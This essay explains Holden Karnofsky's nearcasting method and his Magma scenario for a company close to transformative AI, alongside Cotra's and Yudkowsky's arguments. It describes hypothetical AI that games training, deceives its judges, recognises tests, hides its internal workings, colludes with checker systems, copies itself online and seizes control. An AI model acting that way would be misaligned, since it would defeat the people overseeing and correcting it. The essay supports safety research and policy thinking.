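# Nearcasting: Holden Karnofsky's method of planning as if transformative AI came soon

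## What is nearcasting, and what future did Karnofsky assume?

Nearcasting is a way of planning for very powerful artificial intelligence. The planner assumes that such AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, then works out what AI companies, governments and funders ought to do. Holden Karnofsky named the method in August 2022. He was planning for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world very quickly, for example by automating most scientific and technological progress. He worried mainly about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. He most wanted to avoid an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems disempower humanity and control the future.

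Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2014, which he was still helping to lead in August 2022. He named his blog Cold Takes because most posts sat for a month or more before he published them, as he explains in *About (+highlights)*. *Most important century*, his summary of the blog's central series, describes how he became convinced that humanity faces huge risks and opportunities this century.

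That conviction left Karnofsky with money to give away and no clear idea of where it would help. In the blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he had contrasted two frames. In the "caution" frame, the danger is haste, so the remedy is coordination and restraint. In the "competition" frame, what matters is who builds the technology, so it is important that the right country or company gets there first. Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, explained how the two conflict. Helping a trusted developer move faster may intensify a race and leave less time for safety. Campaigning for restraint may slow down the conscientious developers, who are the most likely to listen, and let a worse one take the lead. A funder who knew how hard it is to make AI behave as intended could choose between these policies. But estimates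 of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%, partly because people were arguing about a technology that might be decades away, in a world nobody could describe.

### The method and its name

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, defined nearcasting as answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that the key events happen in a world relatively similar to today's. He proposed starting there rather than trying to describe a more distant world. The broad form of the assumption allows for an AI built twenty years from now on some new principle, provided that little else has changed by then. The narrower form also assumes that transformative AI comes soon, by methods like those AI companies already concentrate on. Karnofsky's scenario uses the narrower form, and his advice about training AI safely depends on it, since that advice is of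 little use if the training methods turn out to be different.

The name comes from nowcasting. *Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight 'Polls Plus Forecast' Now Shows Clinton With 68% Chance* (The New Civil Rights Movement, 2016) describes three sets of odds that the statistics site FiveThirtyEight published during the 2016 US presidential race. The "now-cast" gave the likely winner if the vote took place that day. The "polls-only" forecast used polls to predict the actual result, and the "polls-plus" forecast added historical and economic data. The now-cast is the easiest to make because it leaves out everything that might happen before election day. That omission also limits it, and The New Civil Rights Movement preferred polls-plus because the election was not happening that day. Karnofsky thought imagining transformative AI in the present was "a bit much", so he allowed a little time to pass but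 kept the world roughly as it was.

One reader objected in the comments that the name, borrowed from "nowcasting", was misleading. Nowcasting has a good reputation because people who forecast elections and the weather have a record of success and find out fairly soon when they are wrong, but nobody forecasting transformative AI has either advantage. The commenter suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint about the name seems fair, and "scenario planning" is a more accurate description. It is a weaker objection to the method itself, because Karnofsky claimed no track record for it.

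Karnofsky had recommended a form of nearcasting before it had that name. In an appendix to the research agenda of February 2022, he suggested an "anytime alignment" perspective to people who wanted to know how hard alignment is. They would imagine it suddenly becoming clear that transformative AI could be built within a few months using current techniques, write down the literal steps they would take to keep it safe, estimate the probability of catastrophe given that plan, and invite others to criticize it. This exercise covered only one technical question, and he offered it as one approach among several. The same appendix also listed the question of how an AI company or government should handle various situations in which it was close to transformative AI, and the August series combined this question with the exercise.

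### Reasons for and against

Karnofsky gave three reasons for nearcasting and called all of them speculative. One is that a nearcast gives planners a starting point. Once they have an answer for a world like today's, they can ask which expected changes would alter it, a much smaller question than the original one.

Nearcasting also focuses attention on the cases where forethought matters most. If transformative AI comes soon, the world will still resemble the present, as nearcasting assumes. There will be little time to think by then, and it will surprise most people, so the few who prepared will have unusual influence. This argument holds even if an early arrival is unlikely, as long as preparation is worth more in that case.

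His remaining reason was that planners can repeat the exercise. Karnofsky guessed that people would learn more by periodically asking what to do if transformative AI were about to arrive than by endlessly refining a plan for AI thirty years away. He thought there were few other feedback loops available, though he did not consider this one "great" or even "good". It may be weaker than he suggested. Planners can compare nearcasts to see how their opinions have changed and whether the assumed world still resembles the real one, but they cannot check whether the advice was right, because nobody has yet faced the situation it is for.

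Karnofsky took most seriously the objection that people reason badly about hypothetical futures, and that most of the knowledge we can be proud of came from observation and experiment. He accepted that nearcasting would be far less trustworthy than good natural science, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He still thought people did too little of it, because the stakes are so high that even a small gain in clarity would be valuable. He also argued that the evidence that people are bad at long-range prediction is weaker than commonly believed, and that past futurists seldom used practices forecasters now recommend, such as attaching numerical probabilities to their claims. Finally, he said that valuable work often comes from taking a neglected question and trying to be reasonable about it, without a proven method. This last argument is the weakest, since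 it would justify almost any method.

Karnofsky more usefully distinguished the parts of a scenario that deserve trust from the parts that don't. He had more confidence in predictions of what a technology will be able to do at a given price than in predictions of which products people will adopt. Similarly, it is reasonable to predict that the planet will warm over several decades, but hopeless to predict rain on a given day a few weeks off. Karnofsky admitted that deciding which parts to trust was a matter of judgement. Another commenter wanted more discipline, and asked people doing this kind of theoretical work to state their assumptions and keep track of each argument and rebuttal.

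### The scenario

Karnofsky took most of his scenario from Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy whom he managed. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published in July 2022, had invented a leading AI company called Magma. Karnofsky kept the company and assumed the following about it and its world:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They have not already built it without noticing.
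- Magma trains its AI by human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), Cotra's name for training one AI on many kinds of task by rewarding what human judges approve of.
- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Either it has a large lead in money, talent or algorithms, or its closest rivals are about as careful as it is.
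- AI models still learn by a kind of trial and error, perhaps with better designs than those of 2022, and researchers can say little about what goes on inside them.
- AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect. It has not fully automated science, it gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage, and the economy is not growing explosively, which Karnofsky defined as more than 30% a year.

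That threshold is roughly ten times the current growth rate of the world economy. At 3% a year an economy takes more than twenty years to double, and at 30% it takes less than three.

Together, these assumptions imply a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid transition from AI of modest effect to AI that transforms the world. If growth is still ordinary and humans still do most of the science a year before a machine can automate it, there is no time for gradual change. Cotra imagined decades of innovation packed into months. Karnofsky expected a much faster transition than most people imagine, but not one quite so fast, and he considered this a key way in which reality was likely to differ from his scenario. Cotra did not expect such a fast takeoff either. She thought it more likely that companies would train and improve many specialised models over years of use, with no real line between deploying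 one model and training the next. She gave transformative AI a more than 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought that the sooner it came, the more closely events would follow the simple story.

Karnofsky kept the fast takeoff because it is easier to think about. Magma has to make one large decision about whether to deploy a very powerful system. In a gradual takeoff, it might decide twenty times a year whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than what is already on sale. He hoped to work out the single decision first and generalise afterwards. This may not work, because a company that would refuse a very large risk may well accept a series of small ones that add up to it.

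### Why the training could end in takeover

The danger in this scenario is that HFDT might not reliably produce AI that does what its developers want, and Cotra argued that by default it would not. She concluded that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, HFDT keeps working until models can advance science by themselves, and companies take only basic and obvious safety measures. She thought it plausible that HFDT would scale that far. The racing and the minimal safety effort were simplifying assumptions, meant to show what would happen if nobody did anything special to prevent a takeover.

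Cotra's story follows one model, Alex, which Magma trains first to predict text and video and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. The tasks include mathematical puzzles, strategy games, programming and business advice. Human judges supply many of the scores, and others are automatic, such as the result of a game. Cotra pointed out that companies already used all these techniques in 2022. Training Alex would need more scale and more varied tasks, but no fundamentally new techniques.

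A model able to automate research would also know a lot about its own position, which Cotra calls situational awareness. Magma wants Alex to do machine-learning research, so Alex has to understand how people train models like itself, and it constantly learns from human reactions. Cotra compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner.

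Magma's judges reward what looks right to them, and they are sometimes wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. Wherever Magma's judges have a similar blind spot, a model that exploits it will outscore an honest one. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game", which means appearing as safe and helpful as possible while disregarding what the developers intended whenever that earns more reward. Magma can remove some of the blind spots by hiring more thoughtful judges, or by setting traps to catch bad behaviour and penalise it. But even if Magma removed them all, honesty would only earn the same reward as playing the game.

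In the laboratory this does limited harm, like employees flattering a boss. After deployment, hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex work on research, including how to make more and better copies, and Magma's staff lose track of what is happening. Cotra likens them to a person from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. At some point a model that still pursues reward would get the most by seizing control of whatever issues it. A model with some other goal would also do better if humans no longer controlled it. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, the penalty would tend to favour models that wait until they can succeed.

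Cotra accepted that Alex might simply want to help people, but she argued that a benevolent Alex would also have had to play the training game, or training would have pushed it away from benevolence. Its scores would therefore look the same as those of an Alex with quite different aims. Others had suggested to her that honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy for a neural network to learn, so training would lead to honesty even if it received somewhat less reward. She thought it rash to count on training that is powerful enough to produce a transformative model but fails to find a strategy that predictably scores better.

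Much depends on that disagreement, and Cotra did not think observing models would easily settle it. Models might stop misbehaving in tests because safety training works, or because they have learned to recognise the tests. The argument also has another gap. Magma's training rewards Alex only up to the end of each episode, a single run at a task, whereas the benefits of a takeover would extend far beyond it. The conclusion therefore depends at least partly on Alex acquiring aims that outlast the episode. Cotra gives good reasons to expect that Alex could plan that far ahead, but they don't establish that it would want to.

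Karnofsky accepted Cotra's argument as a premise and presented a version of it to general readers in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He then dropped the assumption of a minimal safety effort because he wanted to know what a company could achieve if it tried. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), he took from Cotra's analysis only that alignment, the technical problem of building a powerful AI system that behaves as intended, is at least "reasonably hard" in this scenario. He left open for the moment whether it might be insanely hard.

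### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma therefore faces two risks. Action risk is the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe. Magma might deploy its systems to make money or cure cancer after unwittingly training them to pursue some other goal, and the systems might then find a way to disempower humanity. Karnofsky thought free access to the internet could be enough for this, since a capable system could exploit security holes, copy itself until its numbers rivalled the human population, and recruit people to act for it. Inaction risk is the risk that Magma holds back and a less careful developer's AI causes the catastrophe instead.

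Action risk and inaction risk restate the old debate between caution and competition as a problem inside one company. Karnofsky wrote about Magma alone for convenience and said that he would give other AI companies largely the same analysis. But if every company regards its rivals as the careless ones, each can cite inaction risk as a reason to press on, and together they produce the race that all of them fear. In the scenario, the assumed 6 to 24 months of slack keeps this from happening immediately, because Magma can spend that time making its own systems safe without much danger that someone else deploys first.

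## What should the leading AI company do in that scenario?

Karnofsky worked out Magma's best course in two posts. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, from August 2022, is about using the months of slack to make a powerful system safe. The second, from September, is about the deployment problem, which is deciding when and how to build and use powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to building their own. The two problems are connected because Magma wants a safe system largely to help protect against other people's unsafe ones.

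### What Magma wants from its AI

Karnofsky hoped for four properties:

- **Value-alignment.** The AI pursues the aims people would want it to pursue if they fully understood its actions and reasoning.
- **Honesty.** It does not deceive people who ask it straightforward questions.
- **Corrigibility.** It lets people correct it or shut it down.
- **Legibility.** People can easily follow what it is doing and why.

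Value-alignment might be enough by itself if Magma could be sure of it. Since Magma can't, the other three are insurance. An AI with slightly wrong aims is much less dangerous if it reports them truthfully and lets people change them.

All four are hard to train because Magma's judges, as in the story of Alex, can reward only what looks right to them. Rewarding honesty therefore means rewarding answers that match the judges' beliefs. Rewarding clear explanations encourages plausible ones, whether or not they describe how the AI reached its decision. And an AI that accepts correction only while people can enforce it looks the same in training as one that would always accept it.

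Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* offers general readers two analogies. The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean while officials were catching many of his rivals using drugs, but investigators later found that he had led a very sophisticated doping programme. If Magma changes its training and then sees less deception, its AI may only have become better at hiding it. The other analogy is King Lear, who gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him while he held power and showed their contempt once they had it. An AI might likewise behave well only while people can modify it. Volkswagen programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, but regulators could also test the cars on the road. Nobody can responsibly test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

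### Four lines of work

Magma's first task is accurate reinforcement, which means rewarding the behaviour it wants and, above all, not rewarding deception by accident. Because its staff can't examine everything the AI does, Karnofsky suggested an especially large penalty for the bad behaviour that is hardest to detect. He thought even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less rewarding, so Magma's supervision would not have to be perfect.

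Some readers doubted this, and a simple calculation supports them. If successful deception earns the AI one point and supervisors catch deception one time in a hundred, a penalty of 99 points makes deception worthless on average. But if the supervisors also mistake honest work for deception one time in a hundred, the same penalty makes honest work worthless too. Magma needs supervisors who very rarely make that mistake and who know how much deception they are missing. If they believe they catch half of it but catch only a twentieth, they will set the penalty far too low.

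Rewards only cover situations that come up in training, so Magma must also make its AI robust in unfamiliar ones. The main technique is adversarial training, in which people or other AI systems search for situations that bring out bad behaviour and Magma trains the AI to behave better in them. Magma hopes that this also corrects the AI's behaviour in similar situations that nobody found.

In a footnote, Karnofsky illustrated how quickly repeated rounds of training might help. Magma runs five rounds, each dealing with the worst 1% of the behaviour that remains, which gives 0.01^5 = 10^-10, or one in ten billion. This calculation only works if each round reaches a hundred times further into the extremes than the one before, so that any surviving failure belongs to the worst 1% of the worst 1%, and so on. Removing 1% of all behaviour five times would leave about 95% of it.

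The real risk could be much higher. The calculation assumes that each round finds problems the earlier ones missed, but five rounds with the same methods may all miss the same problems. It also gives only the share of situations in which the AI fails, and even a tiny share can mean many failures. At a rate of one in ten billion, a trillion actions would include a hundred bad ones. A misaligned AI also wouldn't encounter dangerous situations at random, and it might look for them. The situation that matters most is a real opportunity to take control, which is also the one training is least likely to include.

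Magma should also close security holes in case one of its systems turns out to be misaligned anyway. These holes include software flaws that an AI could exploit and ways it could manipulate employees, and Magma can use AI to look for both. Closing them limits the harm a misaligned system can do. It also improves training, because an AI that scores better by using an exploit learns to look for exploits.

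Magma's remaining task is to test its AI systems. Staff might give an AI an apparent opportunity to seize control of a simulated environment and see whether it does so. Karnofsky wanted these audits to be intense and random, which should make them harder to prepare for, although a sufficiently capable AI might still recognise a test. A bad result would be useful because Magma could hold its system back and use the evidence to persuade other developers to slow down. Karnofsky thought Magma would be in a much better situation if its systems passed the key tests at the first attempt, because a system that passes only after failing and being retrained may just have learned to pass the tests.

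This is also why he would keep interpretability, a promising tool, for testing rather than training. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is going on inside a model, instead of judging it only by its behaviour. They might find, for example, that a model internally represents something as false while telling people it is true. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky called this "digital neuroscience" and warned against using it to train models. If Magma penalised a model whenever the tool found signs of deception, training would favour any change that removed the signs, including changes that merely hid the deception. If Magma keeps the tool out of training, the model has had no practice at fooling it, so a clean result is still some evidence that the model is not deceptive.

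The drawback is that Magma may learn that a model is deceptive without learning how to fix it. Karnofsky still considered an early warning useful, and he thought it would be quite a bit harder for an AI to disguise its internal workings than to behave deceptively. He put the chance of being able to detect deception and unintended aims at a basic level at around 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away. He also disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president and co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that employs prominent researchers in the field.

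### Limited systems and AI supervisors

Magma could use AI for some of this work instead of relying on human labour, starting with systems that are limited in ways that make them safer rather than with the most powerful AI it can build. For example, an AI that writes the code a particular human programmer would have written has much less room for surprising strategies than one that writes whatever code best achieves a goal. Magma could also build an AI whose goals extend only a few hours ahead, so that it has no reason to behave well now to gain power later. Or it could build one that is good at alignment research but knows too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone.

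Karnofsky was particularly interested in rewarding an AI for how good a human reader judges its plan to be, rather than for the plan's results. The AI then gains nothing by secretly interfering with the results. But it may still gain by writing a plan that only looks good, and this is harder for the reader to notice when the work is more advanced.

Limited AI systems may be able to do a lot when they work together. For instance, a slow AI might consider hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, and a faster one could learn to imitate its choices. But Karnofsky expected unrestricted systems to be more useful eventually, so competition would push companies towards them. An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more powerful, so Magma would still have to choose to use it for safety.

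Magma can also use some AI systems to check others. It might train one to find weaknesses in another's plans, and reward it only for finding them. Karnofsky gave the example of an AI that searches for security flaws. A general-purpose system with hidden aims might not report a flaw that could be useful to it later, but a system trained only to find flaws will score very badly if it reports nothing. Several such systems competing to find flaws the others missed would have even less reason to withhold what they find.

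Humans still have to judge what the checkers report. Karnofsky borrowed an analogy from Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He was unsure whether the child could tell who was right if one candidate accused another of lying. He cited an experiment in which an AI's criticisms of its own answers helped people evaluate those answers. Critics replied that people had found more flaws in the AI's summaries but had not been shown to get better at telling good summaries from bad ones, the skill Magma's judges would need. Systems that are supposed to check each other might also collude.

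Karnofsky worried that all these methods might work well for a while and then fail quietly as AI became more capable. He therefore disliked talk of "solving" the alignment problem. He expected a series of alignment problems, one for each new level of capability. At each stage, Magma would reduce the risk of catastrophe from the systems it was about to use as much as it could, then use those systems to prepare for the next stage.

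### Before Magma has a safe and powerful system

The September post adds another organisation, the International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI, and censures dangerous ones or tries to shut them down. Karnofsky mostly imagined it relying on its reputation, with expert staff and well-argued recommendations that governments would normally follow, perhaps helped by laws that let them act quickly.

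Karnofsky divided the scenario into three phases, although he expected the boundaries to be blurred. In phase 1, Magma does not yet have AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Its main job is the alignment work described above, but it also needs very strong security. Hackers who stole a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, would have the model itself, and they might be much less careful with it. Strong security also helps contain Magma's own AI while nobody knows whether it is safe.

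Magma should also try to make deals with its competitors, such as agreements to share information, stakes in each other's companies, or full mergers. If Magma's rivals owned part of Magma, they would lose less by letting it go first, and all of them could spend more time on safety. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once it was clear who was ahead. In 2022, he believed, companies had radically different ideas about which of them would matter in the long run. Antitrust law would be an obstacle, since it exists partly to stop competitors from cooperating too closely.

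IAIA meanwhile monitors AI projects to learn how close each one is to transformative AI and what precautions it is taking. If IAIA has no legal powers, it needs the projects' permission to do this. It can endorse careful companies, which helps them recruit staff or obtain computing power, and recommend penalties or closure for careless ones. It also shares safety techniques and evidence of danger, including what Magma has learned.

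Neither organisation should share everything. A method for preventing misalignment may help even a careless developer, so it is worth publishing, whereas Magma should keep its weights secret. Much information falls between these extremes. For example, a convincing demonstration that an AI is dangerous may also show how powerful it is, and so encourage others to build one. Karnofsky wanted Magma and IAIA to be able to share such information with careful developers without making it public. He left open how they should decide who counts as careful, which is a serious gap because a company can easily convince itself that the developers it already likes are the careful ones.

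### While careless developers remain a threat

Phase 2 begins when Magma is confident that some of its AI is both very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Other developers may still be close to deploying more dangerous AI. Concern about catastrophe now gives Magma a reason to deploy quickly, because the sooner safe systems are in wide use, the sooner they can reduce the danger from unsafe ones.

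Magma should sell or give away AI that finds and repairs security flaws, leaving fewer for a misaligned system to exploit. It can search its own data for signs that such systems are active. Its ordinary commercial products also help, since a misaligned AI will find it harder to make money or win allies if it has to compete with equally capable safe AI. Magma should also use its safe systems to improve alignment methods and build more powerful successors, so that the most advanced AI in the world remains under a careful developer's control.

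IAIA can adopt these advances as standards. It might require any system above a certain capability level to do as well in alignment tests as one built with the best known methods. Aligned AI could help it detect violations, and countries might have to accept inspections before they could buy the most useful products. Magma and IAIA would also have to prevent people from misusing AI that does exactly what its user wants. Karnofsky discussed this only briefly. He suggested that Magma could train its systems to refuse dangerous requests, but noted that other people might easily train the refusals away.

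Karnofsky gave several reasons why this strategy might not work. Alignment could become harder as systems improve, making it difficult for careful developers to keep their lead. Careless developers could spend more than careful ones. Attack could also be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems would do catastrophic damage even in a world with many more safe ones. In that case, Magma could have the best AI, do nearly everything right, and still fail.

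### Last resorts

If Magma or IAIA concluded in either of these phases that dangerous deployments had to stop everywhere and that milder measures would fail, Karnofsky thought IAIA might ask governments to suppress AI development or deployment by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Aligned AI might help with surveillance or weapons. He also mentioned a more speculative option, chips with built-in features that would let outsiders monitor their use or shut them down. Whoever approached governments would need to know them well, because a warning about dangerous AI might only persuade them to build it before their rivals did.

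As a last resort, Karnofsky thought, Magma might deploy a system that had a real chance of causing a catastrophe because it expected someone else to deploy a worse one. He noted that anyone in Magma's position would be biased towards thinking the world would be safer if they acted first, and he wanted the bar for such a decision to be high. He did not say how high, or who besides Magma and IAIA would check the decision.

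That omission matters more because he assumed that both organisations act for humanity's long-term good and that each believes this of the other. He called the assumption "relatively rosy" and adopted it to set out as many strategies as possible. If it were false, Magma might have to limit itself to what it could do without IAIA, and IAIA might treat Magma as an adversary. Most of the milder measures would still be possible, since Magma can improve its security and repair software without anyone's trust. The drastic measures would be much harder to defend, because a company that was wrong about its own good judgement would use the same arguments to justify force.

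### After the threat of misaligned AI has passed

In phase 3 there is little risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI that takes over the world. By then the world may be almost unrecognisable, with many developers using AI far more advanced than anything available in 2022. But some individuals or governments may still use the technology to seize power and make their rule permanent.

If several groups have a credible chance of dominating the world, Karnofsky suggested that Magma might support a coalition it considers beneficial and lobby it to govern well. IAIA, if its mandate extended that far, might try to broker an enforceable settlement, perhaps with different powers governing different regions. If most governments continue to respect each other's borders, he would rather that AI developers focus on making people more capable and more inclined to care about everyone's good, including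 that of future generations. His plan generally left existing governments in place and treated improving them as a job for the whole world. Helping one coalition to dominate fits poorly with that approach. His discussion of this phase is the least developed of the three.

### What followed for 2022

Karnofsky thought it was too early to campaign for a regulator, but he wanted people to begin the work that a body like IAIA would depend on: figuring out how to monitor AI projects around the world, how to tell whether a system is dangerous, and how to train people whom both companies and governments would trust. AI companies could already strengthen their security, draw up legal agreements for sharing information with selected competitors, get to know the officials they would need to call in an emergency, and put more effort into existing safety techniques. He disagreed with people who saw alignment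 as a purely technical problem that independent researchers could handle, because so much would depend on how careful the leading companies were.

Karnofsky presented the argument to general readers in *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022). He compared AI developers to racers who each want to be in front, though a single mine can endanger them all. He pointed out that the race would be frightening even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. If a safe system took only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, there might still be many developers, and some might skip the extra work.

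He also sketched how global monitoring might develop. Researchers would devise tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies would promise not to build or deploy systems that failed them. Employees and investors would press newer companies to make the same promise, and governments would eventually write it into regulations and treaties. Commercial incentives alone would not produce most of this. Karnofsky pointed out that shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous system, so he wanted AI companies to set up boards and governance structures that could decide to hold one back and stick to that decision.

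## Why does Karnofsky disagree with those who think AI takeover almost certain?

In advising Magma, Karnofsky assumes that a careful AI company has a fair chance of avoiding catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on alignment for about two decades, thinks the chance is close to zero. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), two months before Karnofsky began publishing his nearcast. The "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can reason about almost any subject, as people can.

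### The case for near-certain takeover

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AI that did what was needed with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects that researchers would solve alignment if they had a century and could try again after every failure, but he thinks they will have neither the time nor the chance to retry.

Developers have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can experiment on weaker systems and learn from their mistakes, but nobody would survive a mistake with this one.

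The experiments might still be enough if safety carried over from weak systems to strong ones, but Yudkowsky doubts that it will. Developers can't let an AI do lethal things and then penalise it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that it behaves the same way in dangerous ones. Some problems may also not arise in weak systems. For example, an AI must be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers. If deception is typical in this respect, about half of the other problems will appear even later. A rapid rise in capability could bring many of them at once.

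Yudkowsky also expects capabilities to generalise further than alignment. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal if the AI behaves well in the situations that training covers. His example is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. Once they were intelligent enough, they invented contraception and went to the Moon. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, uses the term "sharp left turn" for the corresponding moment in AI, when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. Yudkowsky takes the example of evolution so seriously because it is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. But evolution had no supervisors who could notice the divergence and change the training.

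Developers could avoid these dangers by building only weak AI, but then someone else would build powerful AI. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that the leader must perform a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show how powerful the leader's AI would have to be.

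Yudkowsky thinks no weak, safe AI could carry out a pivotal act. He argues that if people could plan one and check every step themselves, they could do it already. They would therefore need an AI that finds plans beyond their own abilities, and they wouldn't be able to tell what else those plans would do. Yudkowsky also rejects Magma's idea of having AI systems check each other, because he thinks sufficiently capable ones would make deals at humanity's expense.

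### What Yudkowsky means by dignity

In a post on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that people stop expecting to save humanity and try to help it "die with dignity". Despite the date, he meant nearly all of it. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, log₂(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the probability of survival, so anything that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%.

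This gives people a reason to keep working when success seems hopeless. Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage desperate behaviour. He opposed lying to the public to keep it calm, and he warned against assuming a convenient fact on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. He thought people who repeatedly make such assumptions end up planning for a world that is almost certainly not the real one.

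*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that the phrase "die with dignity" is depressing and unlikely to help anyone improve the odds. That may be true for many people, but it concerns motivation, whereas Karnofsky disagreed about the odds themselves.

### Between 10% and 90%

Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of takeover in his nearcast below 10% or above 90%. There were few leading AI companies in 2022, and he saw a solid hope that all of them would invest heavily in safety and accept long delays. If they did, he thought several approaches to preventing takeover might work. But a single reckless company could still cause disaster, and even careful companies might fail if AI systems colluded or became much more capable than their supervisors.

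Karnofsky suspected that the most confident pessimists were imagining such a gap, usually because they expected AI's abilities to go very suddenly from limited to extraordinary. He would be extremely pessimistic in that situation too. Magma might ask its AI to improve security and get suggestions that looked sensible but created new vulnerabilities. The AI could tell whether an apparent chance to seize power was real or part of its training, and it could disguise its internal workings to pass inspection.

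People who expect success tend to imagine developers taking smaller steps, in which they align AI that is slightly more capable than humans, use it to supervise something slightly more capable, and so on. Even if a breakthrough made vastly superhuman AI possible overnight, developers could run the new algorithm with less computing power to start with a weaker system. Karnofsky found this plausible and said he was not clear what the counter-argument was.

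*AGI Ruin* contains at least two objections to a gradual approach. A competitor may take larger steps, and some problems may first appear when failure is already fatal. Karnofsky also recognised that each step brings a new risk that the old safeguards will stop working. A gradual approach makes it much harder to argue that takeover is almost certain, but it leaves plenty of danger. If each of ten steps had a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

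Karnofsky didn't think takeover required a sudden jump. His failure story, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), begins with AI doing ordinary tasks such as customer service. When it gives false or offensive answers, companies train it to stop. Later systems help with AI research, and some fake their data or steal money. Companies penalise this too, and they see fewer incidents because the systems have learned to avoid getting caught. When a worried employee asks for a pause, a colleague points to the falling number of incidents and the competition. Eventually, researchers who examine the systems' internal workings find signs that many of them aim to gain power, but people dispute the findings and AI already runs much of the economy.

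He also wrote two success stories, one with a gradual takeoff and the other with a more sudden takeoff. In both, a leading AI company and an organisation that sets and monitors standards make many good choices.

### Success without dignity

In March 2023, Karnofsky argued that humanity might survive without making many good choices. He put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the research fields and communities concerned with it hardly grew and produced no very surprising insights.

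Karnofsky began with AI at roughly human level, which might be easy to align. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing probably learns the ordinary idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for. It also learns the idea of fooling the supervisor, but even basic audits may make that difficult. A little reinforcement learning might produce the intended behaviour. The risk would be lower if supervisors approved each step of the AI's work, instead of rewarding it for the results of long tasks that nobody monitored.

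Companies might also take useful precautions for commercial reasons. They could search hard for bad behaviour because they feared lawsuits, or train some AI systems to argue that others were dangerous. Karnofsky hoped companies might find a way to train models based on their internal workings. Such training could teach a model to disguise those workings, but he thought AI at roughly human level might not be capable of this.

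Someone could still build a more powerful or less carefully built system. By then, however, AI would be doing much of the safety research, and might discover an easy method of alignment that kept working as systems improved, or find evidence of danger convincing enough that governments imposed strict standards. It might also become so good at repairing security holes that even very capable AI could be contained. Any of these developments could leave misaligned systems heavily outnumbered, without requiring a single AI to perform a pivotal act.

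Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might become much more powerful than its supervisors before anyone had aligned a human-level system. Even human-level ability might require an AI to have ambitious aims of its own. Attack might also be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He thought each objection plausible but less than 50% likely to be right.

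These judgements are compatible with a lot of pessimism. If each objection had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6^3, or about 22%. If each had an 85% chance, it would be about 0.3%. Moderate disagreements about the objections can therefore produce an enormous disagreement about survival. The objections probably aren't independent, since a sudden jump in capability would strengthen all of them. That makes it more likely that all three are wrong, which favours Karnofsky's view.

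The odds of survival also affect which work seems worth doing. One bit of Yudkowsky's "dignity", a doubling of those odds, adds about 17 percentage points to an even chance of survival but only a tenth of a point to a chance of 0.1%. Karnofsky thought that people who consider humanity almost certainly doomed tend to value only buying time for a miracle and supporting the brilliant people who might produce one. He believed the outcome was still open, so he also valued security work, monitoring, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He compared imperfect safety measures to a bednet with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

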